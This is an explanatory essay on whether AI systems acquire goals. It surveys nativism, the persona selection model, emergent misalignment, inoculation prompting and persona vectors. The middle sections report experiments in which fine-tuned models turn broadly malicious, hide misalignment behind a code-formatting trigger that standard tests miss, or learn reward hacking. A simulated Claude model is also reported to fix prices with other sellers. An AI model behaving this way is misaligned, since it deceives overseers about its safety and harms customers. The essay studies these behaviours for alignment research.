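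In the grid example, the designer supplied most of what was needed to infer the person's goal before the person moved. The designer decided that the moving thing was an agent, which goals it might have and how likely each one was, what the grid looked like, which steps were possible, and how strongly people prefer short routes. The program then multiplied probabilities. If the designer had assumed that people step at random, every step would have a probability of 0.25 under either goal, and the observer's estimate for each goal would stay at 0.5 however many steps the person took.

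When an inverse planning model matches human judgements, that is evidence about what people know and how they use it, but not evidence that they were born knowing it. Lake and colleagues say they are agnostic about where such knowledge comes from, but they doubted that networks trained purely to predict would develop a full representation of agents and goals. Researchers have since built tests for this, such as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark.

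### Should engineers build it in?

In 2016 the argument that machines needed built-in structure rested largely on how slowly they learned. Lake and colleagues pointed to Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned from the screen and the score, played for about 924 hours and still scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions eventually reached 96% of the gamer's score, but one of them was barely better than random play after two hours. Two of Lake's team watched a couple of minutes of expert play and roughly matched the professional within 20 minutes.

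One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to a new game and the network has none. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since a fast learner needs rich prior knowledge, whatever its source.

Marcus went further and wanted engineers to supply some of that knowledge. He described cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of innate algorithms, innate formats for representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. At a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, he proposed ten candidates for innate machinery, including representations of objects, causality, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun said that none of the ten needed to be innate.

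DeepMind's game-playing programs were weaker evidence for LeCun's view than they looked. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", but Marcus correctly pointed out that its programmers had given it the rules of Go, the layout of the board, a method for searching through possible moves, and a way of exploiting the board's symmetry. They left the symmetry method out for chess, where it would have done harm. The rules were one of the larger items on Marcus's list, but in 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without having them to plan with. Its designers still built in the search method.

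Marcus has continued to argue for built-in structure. In a *New York Times* essay of September 2025 (summarised in Simanaitis, 2025, *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*), he called for AI systems to start with core knowledge instead of learning from scratch. In Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* (2025), he argued that people should program some of the rules of the world into AI systems. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which beat human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments it had not seen. As it played, it wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" but asked how robust the ability is.

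Astra seems to support one part of Marcus's long-held view, that symbolic models of the world help. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI's engineers wrote core knowledge into it, and if Astra learned to make such models from training, they did not need to be innate. Marcus complains that little is known about how the system works, so this conclusion could change. For now, Astra seems to fit the position of Lake and colleagues better, since they called for rich prior knowledge, whatever its source.

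Others still build the knowledge in by hand. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that solves puzzles without a neural network, with the help of hand-written pattern-matchers they call a "core knowledge prior". It scores 13.33% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier reasoning test, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. The score is low, but the very low cost suggests that built-in structure can save a lot of computation. The result provides little evidence about whether a machine needs that structure.

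LeCun now gives more weight to the learner's starting state. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes two nested loops of optimisation, modelled on evolution and development. The learner learns during its lifetime in the inner loop, and the outer loop improves the state in which learners begin. Learners would therefore have an innate part, produced by optimisation rather than written by hand. Marcus had already rejected the idea that evolution is just another form of learning, and he regards it as a way of building in prior knowledge. By that description, LeCun is now proposing to build in some prior knowledge.

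### What data can replace

The best argument against the nativists comes from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, and that general methods with more computing power overtook those systems each time.

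Convolution is an example of built-in structure from computer vision. It builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, and Marcus had called it the prior that made deep learning work. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained Transformers on images without convolution. The Transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million.

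Bayes' rule explains why this keeps happening. Suppose one learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right hypothesis and another starts at even odds. The first has a head start of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If each observation favours the right hypothesis by a tenth of a bit on average, the second learner needs about 100 observations to catch up to where the first began. Built-in knowledge therefore saves the learner a fixed amount of data, no matter how much data eventually arrives. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) proves a similar result in a mathematical model of learning, where conceptual knowledge makes up for scarce data and loses its value when data are abundant.

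Nativists answer that children do not have abundant data. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 37 million by the age of five, and Olmo 3 was trained on more than 100,000 times as much text, though this comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches. Spelke makes the same point about game-playing machines, which process far more information than a person could gather in a lifetime. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds symbol-like structure in networks that almost certainly did not start with it, but allows that a learner with only a child's data might need a predisposition towards symbols. It adds that such structure may depend on training data that came from symbol users.

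This is a good answer for children, but it is a weak argument that a language model needs built-in knowledge of agents, because a language model has plenty of data. The exception would be evidence like the first reaches in Woodward's test, which fit both hypotheses equally well, so no amount of it can replace a prior. The nativist case against language models would be much stronger if text were equally uninformative about agents, but people write almost constantly about what other people want and do.

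### Drives are a separate matter

Some researchers argue that humans are born mainly with drives rather than knowledge, and that having goals depends mainly on those drives.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sets out a version of this in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than nine tenths of the brain. Byrnes thinks it starts out with no useful content, rather like a network with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in some detail. It reacts to things like pain, sweetness and cold, and sends out the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

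Despite their apparent disagreement, Spelke and Byrnes could both be right if the innate part is old, simple and mostly outside the cortex. Spelke reports that newborns' tracking of moving objects shows signs of processing in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, and that even animals without a cortex have core systems. Byrnes also allows the steering subsystem to have some crude perception of its own.

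Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly attach feelings to learned concepts. A child learns the concept of death from experience, for example, and the neurons that come to represent it differ from one brain to the next. The genome is fixed before this learning happens, so it cannot specify a connection from those neurons to fear. It can specify a circuit that responds to a taste or a loud noise, because the relevant nerves are in much the same place in everyone. Turner concludes that most human values must develop from simple circuits like these, together with experience.

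The weak point is the word "directly", because genes can reach a learned concept indirectly, by shaping how the animal learns it. A chick has no innate picture of its mother, but it tends early on to follow certain moving things and learn what they look like, so it usually becomes attached to the right hen. Spelke notes that in fetal mice, the retina produces waves of activity that resemble what a moving animal sees, before the mouse has seen anything. She speculates that similar activity might prepare a brain for solid objects. If so, genes can install a concept by supplying the data to learn it from, without specifying where in the brain it will end up.

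In Byrnes's terms, a base model has something like the learning subsystem but nothing like the steering subsystem. The penalty for wrong predictions changes the model's weights, but it does not make one outcome in the world better for the model than another. Any goals the model shows would have to come from imitating people who have drives, or from rewards that developers add later. Byrnes has argued that language models behave like humans because they imitate them, and that brains do not acquire their motives this way.

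Turner's argument implies that a network would not need innate concepts to acquire goals. If people can come to care about their families without an inborn concept of a family, then a network, given a reward and enough experience, could come to pursue things its designers never specified. Its goals would depend partly on the concepts it had when the rewards began, and a language model has many by then.

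## The case that predicting text is enough

People wrote the text used to train base models for purposes such as selling products, winning arguments and getting jobs. On the text-prediction view, a network that learns to predict their words also has to learn a good deal about what they wanted. It can then produce goal-directed behaviour by predicting what someone with a given goal would do next, even if it has no drives of its own.

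### Why it helps to know the writer

Suppose that half the people who review a kettle are happy with it and half are not. A review has reached the words "After a month it", and the next word is either "works" or "leaks". Happy reviewers write "works" nine times out of ten, and unhappy ones write "leaks" nine times out of ten. A predictor that ignores the reviewer's mood can only give each word a probability of 0.5, and its average penalty is 0.69. A better predictor takes into account that the review began with a complaint about the lid, which makes it 90% likely that the reviewer is unhappy. It can then use this formula, known as a mixture:

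P(next word | text so far) = sum over possible writers of [P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far)]

The probability of "leaks" is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average penalty falls to 0.47. The first factor in each product is a posterior probability, which changes with every new word. "Writer" here can also mean a character in a story.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any predictor and cannot show that a network represents writers. Andreas found such representations in a toy network and also discusses an earlier case with real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and the researchers could use its value to tell good reviews from bad ones with 92% accuracy. When they fixed that unit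 at a high or low value, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Andreas argues that predicting text also pushes a model to represent beliefs and desires, which are more complex than being pleased with a kettle, because they too affect what people write. If a text argues that rutabagas are sentient, a good guess about the next sentence depends on what else someone with that rare belief would believe. He acknowledges that the models of 2022 often failed at this. One version of GPT-3 wrote about someone who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then added that she had always made it for them.

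### One character or many

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of models like GPT-3 as simulators. A simulator can run characters with opposite goals without sharing those goals, just as the laws of physics govern both rocks and people. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed this idea into an account of chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*.

They compare a chatbot to a player in a game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. Each answer rules out more objects. They suggest that the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. In the formula, P(writer | text so far) concentrates on fewer characters as the conversation goes on, but it need not settle on one.

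Shanahan and colleagues think it is often good enough to treat a chatbot as playing a single character, but more accurate to picture it as playing many at once. They leave open whether anything inside the network corresponds to these characters.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply these ideas to how developers make assistants. In their persona selection model, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. Under this model, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

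This account can explain some odd behaviour by assistants. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train a model to say this, but most of the people in its training text have bodies, so a network that draws on them to simulate a shopkeeper will sometimes describe the shopkeeper as having a body and clothes.

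The account becomes more precise with numbers, here invented for illustration. Suppose the model gives a prior of 0.95 to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.05 to its being a malicious one. Developers then train it on a response that contains insecure code. If the user did not ask for insecure code, a careful programmer would write it with a probability of 0.01 and a malicious one with a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives

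P(malicious | code) = (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

If the user did ask for it, perhaps to teach a security class, both programmers are equally likely to write it, so you can't tell from the response which one wrote it.

| The user's request | P(code given careful) | P(code given malicious) | P(malicious) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not ask for insecure code | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
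| Hinted that insecure code would do | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Asked for insecure code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues ran an experiment much like the first and last rows of this table. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on coding tasks in which the assistant always gave insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. The fine-tuned models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

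Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because its responses are identical to those in the main experiment and only the reason for them differs.

The effect does not depend on code or on one company's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions, using 5,400 examples per subject. They then asked the models eight unrelated open-ended questions, 30 times each. Depending on the model and subject, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. For models trained on good answers in the same subjects,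 the figure was at most 0.42%.

These rates also show that the Bayes' rule calculation, taken literally, gets the direction of the change right but not its size. With the numbers above, a second example of insecure code would raise the probability of malice to 0.99, and thousands would make it practically certain, yet most answers from these models are still fine.

Part of the explanation may be that there are more than two hypotheses to consider. Someone who is malicious only when writing code would produce the same insecure code as someone who is malicious all the time. More insecure code can't show which of them wrote it, just as, in Woodward's reaching test, more reaches for the bear on the left can't show whether the person wants the bear or the left side. Ordinary friendly conversations can help separate the two, because someone who is malicious all the time would be unlikely to produce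 them.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and friendly chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, as though it were filling in a code template, 25.0% were misaligned. The chat data had apparently taught the model to limit misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code, rather than to stop giving them. A developer who tested only with the standard questions would have thought the model was safe.

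### Asking for the bad behaviour

If training on insecure code does harm because of what the code implies about the Assistant, developers should be able to prevent the harm by changing the request. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and leave it out when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the technique on harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model normally picks up both habits from this training. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

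They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data, and emergent misalignment almost disappeared, although the models still learned to write insecure code. A more specific prompt, which stated that the model's code often has a subtle error, also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. The "malicious, evil" prompt works slightly differently from a request for insecure code, because it explicitly describes the character in this conversation as malicious. The code then adds little to what the model already expects, so training on it does little to change how the model represents the Assistant in other conversations. Tan and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the prompt makes the data less surprising.

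The middle row of the table suggests a further test. The more strongly a prompt makes even a well-behaved model misbehave, the less the misbehaviour should reveal about the model's character, and the better the prompt should protect it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed choosing prompts this way and tested the method in several settings. In four of them, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour beforehand and how well it inoculated was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth, which used a base model, none of the prompts elicited any cheating, so the method could not identify the good ones. Some of those prompts still worked well, which the persona account does not obviously explain.

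Inoculation also has effects that are hard to explain as a change of character. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler might have answered (for example, that his favourite composer was Wagner), mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question had the same unusual formatting as those 90, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without such an instruction in the prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the instruction, they gave it nearly every time. Some also gave it after "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A reader who understood the instruction would not react the same way to its opposite, so the models may have learned to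 respond partly to its wording.

The educational data has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. With such a note, only 0.3% of GPT-4o models' answers were misaligned.

### Telling the model about itself

If the Assistant is a character the network has learned about, then training the network on facts about the character should affect how the Assistant behaves, even without examples to imitate. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

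This suggests a way to inoculate a model, by teaching it that some bad-looking behaviour is acceptable before it learns that behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested the idea on reward hacking, getting a reward by cheating the check instead of doing the task. They wrote about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and kept this view when challenged. They next trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating.

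The documents seem to have made things worse. Models that learned to cheat without them had average misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while the scores of models that had read them were between 0.37 and 0.55. A prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable did work in the same experiment, and kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. (Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no benefit from such prompts in its own models.)

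On a simple version of the persona account, the documents should help, because they seem to contain the same information as the prompt. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can add a new association but have trouble overriding an old one. In another run, they used documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Pangolin also fits this pattern, since the model had no earlier opinion about what language Pangolin spoke. But the result is also a reason for caution about models' descriptions of themselves, because this model described reward hacking as harmless and still became more harmful when it learned to do it.

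### Looking for the characters inside the network

The experiments described so far compare a network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers have also looked for the personas inside the network. One of their tools is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's internal activity into many "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it, and they can strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's behaviour changes.

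Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a feature in GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona". It pushed the original model towards misalignment more strongly than any other feature, and in the pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The fine-tuned model's bad behaviour therefore seems to draw on something the network had already learned from text about such characters.

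Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their open models. Strengthening one of them in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

Fine-tuning models on those documents, however, did not reliably make them misaligned. Fine-tuning did make them misaligned when a language model had first rewritten the same content as questions and answers. Perhaps a story about a villain gives a model no reason to think that the Assistant is one, whereas a villainous answer to a user does. That would fit the persona account, but the style of the machine-written text might also be responsible, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

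Personas seem to form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3. At each checkpoint, they prompted the model to continue stories about contrasting characters, such as an evil one and a harmless one. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the harmless character from its average for the evil one, and called the resulting direction a persona vector. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. A person would need about thirty thousand years to read all the pretraining text, and about one lifetime to read that fraction of it. Adding one of these early vectors to the post-trained model's internal activity still made the model behave more like the character.

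Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a persona shows but does not create it. Preference optimization accounted for most of the suppression of the evil and sycophantic personas, and reinforcement learning added little. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds a similar pattern for emotions, which base models represent as clearly as their post-trained versions do. But a model can have a persona available without acting it out. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the effect of putting desired values into the pretraining text appeared mostly after post-training.

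All of these methods are better at finding representations from pretraining than ones added later. Testing a vector from a base model on the finished model shows whether the original representation survives, but not whether post-training has added another alongside it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that the features researchers can interpret may come disproportionately from pretraining. They also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the post-trained model. Those few features could still matter a great deal, but nobody has yet measured how much they do.

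### Could the account explain anything?

Critics object that the persona selection model explains results after the fact and could have explained the opposite results just as well. Most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless or in a hurry. If training a language model on such code had only made it sloppy, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred a sloppy persona.

Adding such a programmer to the earlier example shows how much the result depends on the assumed probabilities. If the priors are 0.75 for careful, 0.20 for careless and 0.05 for malicious, and the careless programmer writes insecure code with a probability of 0.4, then after one unrequested example the probabilities are 0.71 for careless and only 0.22 for malicious. Nobody has measured the real priors, so the account does not predict how misaligned the model should become.

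Still, the probability of malice has risen from 0.05 to 0.22, and emergent misalignment is likewise a rise relative to the model before fine-tuning. The training data also makes carelessness less likely than the objection assumes, because the assistant inserts a vulnerability into every answer. In another example that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to behave as though it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. It is harder to see how the persona account could have predicted the opposite result here, a more modern assistant.

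The objection is stronger in other cases. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment after training models only on unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model detects malign intent even there, but they could just as easily have said that it inferred a harmless eccentric. Marks and colleagues can also explain behaviour that isn't human-like. When a model says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest that the network is trying to simulate a competent Assistant but lacks the ability, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will get it wrong in a character's dialogue. This is plausible, but if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and the rest is treated as error, the theory needs to make some risky predictions. One was that how well a prompt elicits a behaviour would be linked to how well it inoculates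 against it. That mostly held up, but the prediction that documents would inoculate as well as prompts did not.

### Does it still apply after heavy reinforcement learning?

Other critics say the account describes older models. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than they used to, and it rewards whatever works, whether or not any person in the training text would have done it. The Assistant might start out as a recognisable character and gradually change into something with no counterpart in the pretraining data.

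Marks and colleagues accept that a network could develop a new kind of agency during post-training. They note that networks can learn to pursue a goal starting from random weights, as game-playing programs do, and they expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for this. They still expect personas to last, because they think adapting one of the many kinds of agent a network can already simulate is easier than developing a new kind of agency from nothing.

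Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new. Models in one study struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, while small models in another seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition. They are unsure how complete the account is, including whether anything besides the persona has goals, and they think it could become much less useful.

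### Simulating an agent and being one

Even if the persona account is entirely right, it may only explain how a network portrays agents. Marks and colleagues say it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as readers do with characters in novels, but warn against ascribing them to the network itself. In *Large Language Models*, a summary of his research, Shanahan also advises against taking talk of a model's beliefs too literally for now, although he thinks changes to these systems could gradually make such talk more legitimate.

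For many practical purposes, whether a goal belongs to the network or to a character matters less than it seems. An assistant that can run commands does whatever its character would do, so the character can cause real harm, unlike a murderer in a novel. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with other sellers to fix prices. If the sellers had been real, their customers would have paid the higher prices either way.

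The distinction matters more for how long a goal lasts. A simulated character keeps its goal only while the text makes that character likely, and under the mixture formula a single sentence can bring in a different character. In Dubiński's experiments, a formatting instruction was enough to turn a friendly assistant into a malicious one. An agent with its own goal should be harder to divert, and would try to return to the goal after an interruption. Text prediction can explain why a model can predict how such an agent would behave, but it is less clear that text prediction can make the model itself persist in the same way when nothing in the text prompts it to.

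## The case that acting and feedback are needed

People who think a system has to act before it can have goals often start from Piaget. He held that infants construct their understanding of the world through what they do, a view known as constructivism. An infant kicks, the dolls hanging over the cot shake, and the infant kicks again to make them shake again. Piaget thought that for months infants mostly repeat actions whose results they first discovered by accident. Towards the end of the first year they start to choose a result and then look for a way to get it, for instance by pushing a cushion aside to reach a toy. If he was right, infants learn what a goal is by pursuing one, and only then can they see goals in what other people do.

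### Sticky mittens

Researchers can't stop infants from acting to find out what they would then fail to learn, but they can help them act earlier than usual. Three-month-olds swipe at toys but can rarely pick them up. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave infants of about this age Velcro mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens, so that even a clumsy swipe could pick up a toy.

Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham combined the mittens with Woodward's reaching test in 2005. Some three-month-olds played with the mittens for a few minutes and then watched a person in a mitten reach for one of two toys. Others watched first and played afterwards. When the toys swapped places, only the infants who had played first looked longer when the person reached for the other toy. In 2014 Sarah Gerson and Woodward tested whether seeing the toys move was enough. They compared 30 infants who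 used the mittens with 30 who only watched someone else use them, and only using them made a difference. The benefit of such brief practice did not carry over well to a new setting.

Acting might teach an infant more than watching does, because the infant presumably has some idea of what its own reach is for. When it watches someone reach for a bear on the left, it has to work out whether the person wants the bear or the left side. It wouldn't have to work this out for its own reaches, so it could use them to learn how movements and goals go together.

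Infants can also learn this without the mittens. The three-month-olds tested by Woo and colleagues learned it just by watching, before they could reach. Adults born without arms are a harder case for the constructivist. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that such adults recognise and predict other people's arm movements as well as anybody else. A constructivist can reply that these adults have pursued plenty of goals by other means, and that even a three-month-old pursues a goal when it cries for milk. This is true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because every infant has pursued some goal.

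Two studies also cast doubt on how much the sticky mittens teach infants. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, followed 96 three-month-olds in Sweden, some of whom practised with the mittens every day for two weeks. The practice did not improve their reaching. *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching* describes an experiment in which only the infants whose mittens were *not* sticky ended up reaching significantly more than infants with no practice. Both studies measured reaching, not goal attribution, so they don't contradict the 2005 result. Most other evidence linking infants' motor skills to their understanding of other people is correlational, as *The sticky mittens paradigm* points out. Acting probably helps infants see that reaches are for objects, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

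### Exploring to gain control

Alison Gopnik has taken the constructivist idea in a more mathematical direction. When children explore, they might be looking for variety, for information or for control. Researchers in reinforcement learning have a measure of control called empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

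Here s is the current state, A is the action, S′ is the next state, and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the action gives about the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. For example, an agent might be in a room with four buttons and four lamps, and press each button equally often.

| What the buttons do | Variety of results (entropy) | Empowerment |
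|---|---|---|
| Each lights its own lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each lights its own lamp half the time and a random lamp otherwise | 2 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Each lights a random lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| All light the same lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that sought only variety would have no reason to prefer any of the first three rooms over the others. Artificial agents do sometimes get stuck this way, watching a source of random noise. An agent that sought empowerment would leave the third room, but to know that it should, it would have to learn what causes what. Gopnik argues that learning causes and gaining control are therefore nearly the same process. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, reports that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are when they choose what to try.

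*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 children aged eight to twelve, 24 adults and several kinds of artificial agent in Crafter, a simple game like Minecraft. The people played for up to 20 minutes with no score and no assigned goal. One kind of agent got rewards for reaching varied states, another for finding new ones, and a third for achievements in the game, such as making a pickaxe. Each agent trained for a million steps.

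Adults explored best and beat both kinds of curious agent on every measure. The agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach a similar level. In both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that explorers benefit from seeking novelty first and control later. All three measures (variety, information and empowerment) were associated with progress in the game in both age groups, though among children the link was weaker for information. In a 2025 preprint of the same study, Lidayan and colleagues found no reliable link for information, so that link seems to depend on the analysis.

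The experiment shows that people explore well without anyone rewarding them, an ability nobody has yet built into an agent that starts from scratch. It doesn't show that a wish for control makes people explore well. The empowerment score adds up over all the game states a player has experienced, and a player who makes more tools reaches more states, so progress tends to raise the score whatever the player wanted. Most of the children also weren't starting from nothing, since 77% had played Minecraft before.

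### Consequence-blindness

A base model learns without acting on its environment. Its training text already exists, and nothing the model predicts can change it, so janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls the training consequence-blind.

An example adapted from Caspar Oesterheld's comment on janus's post shows what follows from this. In half of a collection of stories, the heroine opens the left door and the next word is always "Nothing". In the other half, she opens the right door and the next word is one of eight equally likely monsters. A model that gives each door a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 on the door and 1.04 on the word after it. Suppose the model instead gives the left door a probability of 0.9 because the word after it is easier to predict. Its penalty on the door rises to 1.20, but its penalty on the word after the door stays at 1.04 because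 its prediction doesn't change which door she opens. If the model chose the door and were scored only on predicting the word after it, it could reduce its penalty to zero by always choosing the left.

A base model can predict text better if it learns the consequences of what characters do, such as what happens after one of them makes a threat. But its training doesn't reward it for writing a threat in order to bring about those consequences.

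A consequence-blind model can still look beyond the next word. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". Training rewards this because the facts help the model predict later words. Janus notes that a consequence-blind model can also play a power-hungry character, and that a training goal with some property does not guarantee a model with the same property. So the argument supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that pretraining does not reward a model for steering events.

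### When models read what they wrote

Consequence-blindness depends on the text being independent of the model, and this is less and less true. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) examines the change using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, living things try to reduce the difference between what they predict and what they sense. They can do this by changing the prediction or by acting, as when someone who expects to be warm but feels cold puts on a coat.

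Language models already do the first of these in training. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they also act, since their words end up on web pages and people carry out their plans. What is missing is that the models mostly don't get to perceive the results. There are three ways this could change, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

- developers train the next model on web text that includes the last one's output
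- developers fine-tune a model on its conversations with users
- a model learns continuously from what it writes and how people respond

Kulveit and colleagues predict that tighter feedback loops will make models more agentic, even if nobody intends it, and more aware of themselves. They imagine a person who sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which person on screen they are. Knowing their hair colour would help, but waving a hand and watching for the movement would work much better.

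The prediction about self-awareness is easier to accept than the one about agency, because training on earlier models' output rewards a model for learning how such models write. But that output is fixed during training, like any other text. If an earlier model filled the web with stories about left doors, its successor will learn to expect more left doors and will receive a lower penalty, but training never rewarded the earlier model for writing them. Habits could still spread from one generation to the next in this way, and janus says it is unclear how far this weakens consequence-blindness.

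Active inference also needs something to make one outcome preferable to another. A body in effect predicts a temperature of 37 degrees and doesn't revise the prediction, so it has to act to keep its temperature there. A language model has no such fixed prediction unless someone supplies it, which raises the question of drives again. Reinforcement learning supplies a reward, and it also feeds the results of the model's actions back into its training much more directly.

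### Libraries or agents?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare language models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others have found out. They think it is a mistake to see the models as agents in the making. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but it has no goals. People and other animals, by contrast, act on a changing world, revise their models of it and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but they say larger models of the current kind won't. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on their paper, calls the opposite view a "category error".

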